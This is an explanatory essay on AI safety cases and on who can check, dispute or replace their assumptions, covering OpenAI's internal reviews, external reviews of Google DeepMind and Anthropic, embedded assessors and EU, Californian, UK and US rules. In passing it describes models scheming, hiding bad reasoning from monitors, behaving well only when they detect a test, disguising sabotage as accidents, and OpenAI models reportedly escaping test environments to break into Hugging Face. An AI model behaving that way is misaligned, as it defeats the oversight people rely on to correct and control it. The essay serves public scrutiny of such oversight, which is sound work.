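On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases that its teams should complete before they start or continue a major reinforcement learning run. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 (Bu Shuqing) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the procedure begins with a safety case on how the training discourages bad behaviour and how the company isolates and monitors the model. A second team member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

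Other rules support this. The leader in charge of a run is answerable for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to verify the claims. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI follows a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still putting all this into practice when it published the guidelines, and expected them to change.

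A check like this should be good at catching mistakes. The dissenter may know the model and the test logs better than most outsiders, and so can spot that the testers stopped too early or chose exercises that the model happens to fail. A second estimate of the risk is also useful, because if the two differ by a factor of ten, the reviewers can ask which assumption accounts for the gap.

The vetoes make it easier to stop a run than to approve one. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one notices is 87.5% if they judge independently, but it may be no better than 50% if they all rely on the same briefing and share the same blind spot. In OpenAI's procedure, the reviewers work for the same company and stand to gain from the same model, so their judgments are unlikely to be fully independent.

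Internal review cannot solve every problem. The dissenter may never have heard of an attack method that a government keeps secret. The procedure also gives the people who would bear the risk no say in how much of it is acceptable. A dissenter can argue that the training team has underestimated a risk, but if both agree that it is one in a thousand, the company still decides whether that is low enough.

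Deadlines can override an internal check even when someone inside has the right information. The day after OpenAI published its guidelines, a New York Times investigation reported that two employees had warned top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments (carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. A veto might have changed the outcome, but only if it had belonged to one of those two employees or to someone willing to miss the release date.

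Dissent also requires people who feel safe enough to write it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's oversight bodies, argues that the handling of the dismissals has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The three are parties to the dispute, and their letter can't establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. But the fear they describe could spread whatever the reasons were, and a researcher assigned to write the next dissenting report might well soften it. Their first recommendation is that OpenAI keep the promise it made the month before to let outside safety auditors work inside the company.

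## What happens when outsiders examine the assumptions?

An outside reviewer could have the power to check a safety case, to dispute its assumptions, or to replace them. The invented filter from earlier lets through 0.1% of attempts and passes because the developer assumes that an attacker makes 100 of them. A reviewer who can check the case repeats the tests and the arithmetic, and confirms that 100 attempts give a risk of 9.5%. A reviewer who can dispute the assumptions can argue, to the developer or in public, that real attackers make 1,000 attempts. A reviewer who can replace the assumptions puts 1,000 into the calculation the release depends on, and the model fails.

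Outsiders can now check and dispute the leading AI companies' assumptions to some extent, mostly on terms the companies set. They cannot replace an assumption themselves, but they have sometimes persuaded a company to change one.

### A review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities because the model did badly on tests of them.

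Barrett and colleagues reviewed this case in April 2026. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They tried to show that the model was unsafe, to counter the natural bias of those who had written the case.

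Barrett and colleagues began with the main claim and found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, the company had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left society to decide which harms qualify. They replied that society has not agreed on a definition, so a developer has to state what scale of harm its case covers. They could not review the claim without a threshold, so they chose one themselves, which was a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

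This choice affects one of the reviewers' main objections. Google DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, and that a model under similar oversight would therefore need exceptional stealth. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which ordinary controls let a harmful change through without anyone needing stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

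The CrowdStrike incident counts as severe harm under the reviewers' own threshold, but the Knight Capital incident doesn't. Probably neither counts under OpenAI's 2025 framework, where the threshold starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Without a stated threshold, Google DeepMind could dismiss almost any counterexample by saying the harm was too small, and nobody could show that it was wrong. A missing threshold is therefore harder to dispute than a bad one. The company could also reply that both incidents were accidents. But if an accident can get past the controls, a model's sabotage disguised as an accident might too.

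If the reviewers are right that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, the model's poor results on the stealth tests no longer support the safety case, which then depends entirely on the tests of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues also doubted that Google DeepMind had chosen the right threshold for situational awareness. The papers Google DeepMind cited support the idea that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the minimum a model would need.

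The case covers "internal deployment", but that term was also unclear. It might mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. A mistake that would be contained in a research team could, across Google, reach a large part of the world's phones. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around it, or whether the case covered a person misusing a model that was also scheming. Google DeepMind also had not explained what would make the case stop being valid. Developers deliberately improve some of the abilities that would undermine it, because those abilities also make a model more useful.

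The test results held up better. Barrett and colleagues thought the results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on these tests, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that the model lacks the abilities in real use. This was partly because the company had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could. The reviewers considered expressing the strength of the evidence as numbers but decided that the numbers would be too subjective.

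They also praised the case as unusually explicit compared with what other developers publish, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They may have held it to a stricter standard than Google DeepMind intended, because they assessed it as the basis for a release decision but could not find out whether it had been used for one or written only as research. The review came too late to affect the release, since the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from June 2025.

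### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, has worked much more closely with Anthropic. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared alongside it.

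For this review, METR read an unredacted version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

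The most useful result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such things down, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer with only the published report could have disputed the assumption but could not have found out that it was doubtful.

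Some disagreements remained, including one about elicitation effort. Anthropic had observed that the model often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might reliably do hour-long software tasks if someone spent heavily on the tools around it, for example by taking a vote over 1,000 attempts. METR considered this disagreement minor because an hour-long task is still far easier than serious sabotage. Over the whole process, the significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three and the minor ones from 17 to nine.

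METR could not directly verify some of what it heard, including Anthropic's estimate of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. A review like this works if the developer cooperates, as Anthropic seems to have done, but a developer that wanted to mislead the reviewers could probably have done so.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. This time METR had stronger objections to the evidence about what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed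 up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. The sample was also very small. If one in ten of the company's researchers believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about tests of the model's intentions. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, and METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios. It therefore remained uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers. Anthropic's 2025 list of essential assumptions had also included the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at large scale, where it might have more opportunities for sabotage. METR noticed that the 2026 list omitted this assumption and asked Anthropic to restore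 it.

Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Most of these concerned reasoning that Anthropic had not spelled out. METR kept its objections to the survey and the artificial scenarios, probably because answering them would have required new experiments.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that models automate research and development. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". It also objected that the argument overlooked a possible route to harm, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research itself. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public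 report that the model had automated a key field.

METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time but found the argument for it weaker than Anthropic did. In both 2026 reviews, part of METR's confidence came from what had happened since the model's release. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model, and it is weak evidence about a stronger successor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

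Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's March review. It did not, and METR rephrased only one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. It had already negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint pilot assessment of several companies in which none had the right to approve the industry-wide report. METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

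### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models deceive people, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests happen too late. It points out that the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of the finished model could have prevented it. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as what it monitors and how it reacts to a warning, and an outsider can't learn about those by testing the model.

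The proposed remedy is an embedded assessor, an external reviewer who works inside the developer and has access to its internal material. After the break-in, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12, 2026.

Ten days later OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors should have enough access to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and find risks that it missed. A safety case should state its assumptions, its uncertainties and the risk that remains. Reviewers would then not have to supply a threshold themselves, as Barrett and colleagues did. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and the right to request redactions.

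In November, OpenAI announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ a good deal in how much the assessor can decide.

| Assessor | What it examines | What is known about its terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |
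| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities and experiments within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with access to selected tests and a handful of models |

OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope beforehand, and OpenAI controls access. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, Transluce can request more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If Transluce and OpenAI's staff can't settle a dispute over access, Transluce can take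 it to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

METR seems to have the most freedom within its scope. It can decide what to search for in the training run and how hard to push the model in its own experiments. But OpenAI and METR agreed on the run in advance, so the first assessment would not cover a problem in a smaller run, just as OpenAI's own monitoring did not cover some runs before the Hugging Face break-in.

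The assessors write their own reports, and OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length. They rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but allow OpenAI to request the removal of evidence that supports a finding. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce can do the same, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions will receive Transluce's full findings, so it may learn of a problem that the public does not.

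A separate rule covers what employees tell the assessors. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team stopped testing early to meet a release date. Apollo can publish the claim only if it can confirm it independently, for example from the test logs, or if OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings. It also makes the reasons behind a choice harder to publish than the test results, because people often discuss those reasons without writing them down.

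### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported stronger criticism from Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

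OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, argued that these assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they examine.

This defence is fairly strong when an assessor is checking a result. To find out whether a model misbehaved during a training run, METR needs the run's records much more than the company's messages. The defence is weaker when an assessor is looking for assumptions that nobody wrote down. An engineer who thinks a threshold was set to suit the release schedule is unlikely to say so if the assessor must first tell the company about the conversation, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

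Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has retreated from Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord, a separate agreement, and does not mention the pledge. Both sides could still prove right about the programme's direction. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

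It is less clear what has come of Anthropic's pledge, which prompted OpenAI's. In October, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. NPR reports that a METR assessment published in November caused concern about how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new models. But METR had been reviewing Anthropic's work for more than a year by then, so the assessment is not by itself evidence that Anthropic has kept its pledge.

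### Who can check, dispute or replace?

| Reviewer | Can it check results? | Can it dispute assumptions? | Can it replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, on Google DeepMind | Only from public material | Yes, in public | No |
| METR, on Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 reports | Partly, with internal documents and answers it could not always verify | Yes, though Anthropic could have blocked publication of the March 2026 review | No |
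| METR, at OpenAI | Yes, for one large training run | Yes, within the agreed scope | No |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Yes, for its four questions about models undermining control | Yes, subject to redaction and the rule on employees' statements | No |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Yes, for the tests OpenAI shares | Yes, but in public only about released models | No |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Yes, for the training it analyses | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers | No |

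An assessor that runs its own experiments replaces some of the developer's choices, but only in its own results. METR may test OpenAI's model more intensively than OpenAI did and get a worse result, but OpenAI would still decide whether to change its safety case. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues chose a definition of severe harm, but Google DeepMind had no obligation to adopt it.

Disputing a weak assumption can still have a large effect if the developer doesn't want to defend it in public, and Anthropic's correction about its training shows that private questions can work too. The effect is likely to be smallest when accepting the objection would delay a release. An AI developer can release a model without METR's approval, whereas a company's auditor can refuse to sign accounts it disagrees with.

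The company side also influences whether a review takes place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an external review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of that report's core threats. An external reviewer could have disputed that omission knowing Anthropic's reasons for it, whereas Mowshowitz had only the published text.

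## What do AI laws let regulators decide?

An outside assessor who doubts an assumption can only argue with the developer. A law could make the developer reveal and defend the assumption, or let an authority overrule it. The European Union has had enforceable powers of this kind since August 2026. California mainly requires companies to publish their policies, and the United Kingdom has no law on the subject.

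| | Who sets the parameters? | Must the developer disclose them? | Must it justify them? | Can an authority override them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer, within some minimum rules | Yes, to the regulator, though the public may see only a summary | Yes, for the acceptability threshold and the decision to go ahead | It can order stronger safeguards or take the model off the market |
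| California | The developer, though the law defines catastrophic harm | It must publish how it sets its thresholds | Only when it makes a major change to its framework | No |
| United Kingdom | The developer | No | No | No |

### How the EU could act on a doubtful assumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Yicai, lists the powers that the Commission's AI Office then gained. The office can demand documents and information (Article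 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical filter, which passes because the safety case assumes an attacker makes only 100 attempts, sells its model in Europe. The AI Office could ask for evidence for that number. If the answer did not settle whether the developer had met its duties, or if the Office wanted to investigate a systemic risk, the Office could test the filter or appoint independent experts to do so. The testers might make 1,000 attempts and find the 63% chance of a breach that the developer's case left out. If this raised a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could require better safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

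The Commission's own testers would have chosen a number, and the Commission could act on their result without having to persuade the developer to write 1,000 into its safety case.

But the Commission has to find the problem first. In the older safety case industries, an operator often cannot start until a regulator accepts its case. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model before release, but the developer does not need its approval to go ahead. If the Office is short of staff, or doesn't know that the figure of 100 exists, the developer's choice stands.

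Before ordering anything, the AI Office may also open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk in a particular way, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. For example, a developer could promise to repeat its tests with a larger token budget every three months. This is probably the easiest way for a specific testing assumption to become an obligation, although the developer would have to propose it.

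Stan gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. It could be fined for withholding information, refusing access or ignoring an order, as well as for neglecting its duties under the Act.

### What the Code of Practice fixes

The Act doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign the Code and then follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, have to show by other means that they meet their duties.

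| Parameter | What the Code fixes | What the developer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scope | Every signatory must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Which other risks to add, and which routes to harm to examine |
| Attacker strength | Protection against theft must cover at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state | How skilled, rich and persistent these people are |
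| Elicitation effort | Testers must match what likely misusers could realistically get out of the model | Who the likely misusers are, and what they could do |
| Acceptability threshold | The developer must normally define measurable levels of capability and add a safety margin | Where the levels lie, and how wide the margin is |
| How long the case stays valid | The developer must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions | How much change in between would call for an earlier update |

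The rule on elicitation would prevent one of the inconsistencies found in the cyber tests. A developer could not assume an attacker with $1,000 and then test the model on a budget of a few cents. But the rule doesn't set the attacker's budget, so one developer could assume $1,000 and another $30,000, and both would comply if their testing matched their assumption. In nuclear security, by contrast, a public authority defines the attacker.

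The safety margin has to allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, tests that didn't show everything the model could do, and safeguards that attackers get past. The Code does not specify how wide the margin should be. In AISI's example of a model tested with a small token budget, the score was 15 percentage points below a limit of 20%. That margin would be too small, even though it looks generous.

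Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Those conditions are in effect the main defeaters. OpenAI makes almost the same commitment in its governance framework. The report to the AI Office must also cover how the company reached its decision and whether anyone outside the company influenced it. Signatories only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

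Martino Lena thinks these requirements leave developers too much discretion. Under the Code, developers must justify their acceptance criteria, but the justification doesn't have to meet any standard, and they largely decide what is relevant enough to disclose. Two companies could both comply and still give the AI Office reports that it can't compare. She thinks fixed safety standards are too optimistic while the technology is changing so fast, so she wants regulators to specify which decisions need a justification, using a public list of judgment calls that the AI Office would be responsible for.

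Her objection is stronger for some parameters than for others. The developer has to justify its threshold openly as a decision about acceptable risk. But the same report can present a decision about testing, such as when to stop, as a line about method. The AI Office can still ask about that decision under Article 91 if someone there notices it.

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. The second exemption is understandable, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the duty. A developer that relies on it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

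### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI.) The Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not say which companies had received the requests.

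The requests came a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reports, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their advanced models under control and warned that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a recall is the Act's harshest measure and that the Commission had not previously raised it publicly over specific incidents. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still treated the episode as the first test of the rules.

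A recall would have done little against the Hugging Face break-in, because the models involved included one that OpenAI had not released. The Commission can take a model away from European customers, but that does not stop a company in California from training or testing it. Requests for information may be more useful, because they can reveal what the developer had assumed about its test environment. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Officials could then ask about such assumptions much earlier.

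The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. It may help regulators find assumptions that nobody wrote down. For example, Apollo Research may be unable to publish an OpenAI engineer's claim that a team stopped testing early, but the engineer could tell the AI Office, which can demand the test logs.

### California's definition of catastrophe

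California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and the extent to which outsiders were involved.

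The law itself defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 uses nearly the same figures. They are far lower than those in its older framework, by a factor of at least 100 for financial damage, so a legislature has already changed one of the company's parameters. OpenAI probably put harmful manipulation back on its list for a similar reason, since the EU's Code requires signatories to assess it.

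These figures set the severity part of the acceptability threshold, but not how likely an event may be before a developer has to hold a model back. SB 53 covers "foreseeable and material" risks, and a developer could reasonably apply those words to a chance of one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

SB 53 also limits the scope of threats. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that evade human control, and cyberattacks or certain serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that coaches a novice through a cyberattack step by step seems to fall outside this scope, since the novice is supervising the attack. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues addresses this situation. A developer can cover this threat voluntarily, as OpenAI does, but SB 53 does not appear to require it.

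A developer doesn't have to state the number of attempts it assumed, the attacker's budget or the computing power it allowed in its tests. It has to follow its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that publicly says it tests its filters against 100 attempts, and does so, has kept its word even if real attackers make 1,000. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

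Enforcing a company's own promises may also encourage companies to make vague ones. A developer that commits to using 50 million tokens per test breaks the law if it uses 10 million, but a violation is much harder to prove if the developer committed only to "appropriate" testing. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days, so a developer would have to explain replacing a specific number with a vague term.

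New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have allowed a court to decide, after the fact, whether the developer's threshold had been reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's SB 53. The act requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois also has a framework modelled on SB 53.

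### The argument for letting companies design their own practices

The most detailed defence of California's approach is a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study led by Scott Singer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) starts from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims.

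This argument is persuasive for decisions about testing. A legislature that had fixed a token budget in 2025 would probably have chosen one that was too small by 2026. AISI has moved to much larger budgets, and amending a statute to match such changes would be slow.

It works less well for the acceptability threshold, because expertise in training models doesn't give a company a better claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. The study's summary does not separate the two kinds of choice. It gives companies the job of designing "appropriate" risk management practices, but part of the disagreement is over how much risk is appropriate.

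Regulators also need a way to verify what developers tell them. The EU's AI Office can run its own tests on a model, but SB 53 gives no California agency that power. The state relies instead on published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to go further than SB 53, by strengthening its capacity to evaluate models and making sure that it hears enough about serious incidents.

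They list the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. This choice may matter more for parameters than the text of the statute. A law intended to generate evidence will not generate much if one company tests at 2.5 million tokens, another tests at 50 million, and both report their results without publishing those figures.

Three people who worked on the study have since joined organisations with a stake in its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. The study discloses these moves. They don't make its argument wrong, but they show that few people understand these systems well enough to regulate them, and that those people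 move easily between the companies and the state.

### Proposals for federal rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law in force. OpenAI's embedded assessments are based on an agreement, the White House Accord of 2026, rather than a statute. OpenAI still has to agree to the scope of each assessment, so the Accord has not given outsiders the right to choose which assumptions to examine.

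In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate, which was drafting a framework, to let the government set binding safety standards. In a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but objected that they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". It also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

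*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a more specific plan, in which federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST and the Department of Energy's laboratories, would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The paper bases this approach on the department's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. The agencies would publish the levels within six months and check them against real incidents. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies.

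Under this plan the government would take over setting the threat scope and much of the acceptability threshold. It would also need rules for elicitation effort, because someone has to test a model before assigning it a hazard level. The same model can score above or below a cutoff depending on the token budget, so a developer that ran its own tests could choose its model's hazard level by choosing the budget. Examiners inside the company might prevent this, provided they could order further tests.

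Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control, which amounts to requiring a safety case before training. He also called for common standards for testing capabilities and assessing risks, so that countries could compare evidence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

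Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or at 0.1%. Zero doesn't work as a parameter because no set of tests can show that a risk is zero. A developer that applied the limit literally could never train a frontier model, so one that does train them must be using some other number. Altman also said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, which is easier to act on because a government could set that number.

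### The British committee's report

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that decisions about the risks society should accept, and the safeguards needed, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Researchers and companies would inform those decisions but not make them.

The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and recommends ways to close each one. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Others are that the state has no legal right of access to models, that nobody independently verifies safety claims, and that no authority can restrict or halt a release. The committee also thinks Britain may need a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules for known risks. A broad duty would suit the British tradition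 of setting a goal and letting the firm choose the method. But unless someone also defined a tolerable level of risk, a developer might learn only after something went wrong whether its threshold was strict enough.

AISI is not a regulator. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee AISI access to new models, or guarantee any action when AISI and a company assess a model differently.

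Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let AISI test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then committed itself to embedded evaluators just days later. She accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but she is concerned that access depends on a company's good faith when regulators should decide it.

A British law would have less reach than an American one, because most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could set a threshold for models offered to British customers, and a large company might apply it everywhere to avoid running two versions. But Parliament could do little about models that people have already downloaded, and the committee expects models that anyone can download to spread quickly because they are cheap.

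The government had said little about its plans before the report appeared. In September, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee only that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions. On 30 November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

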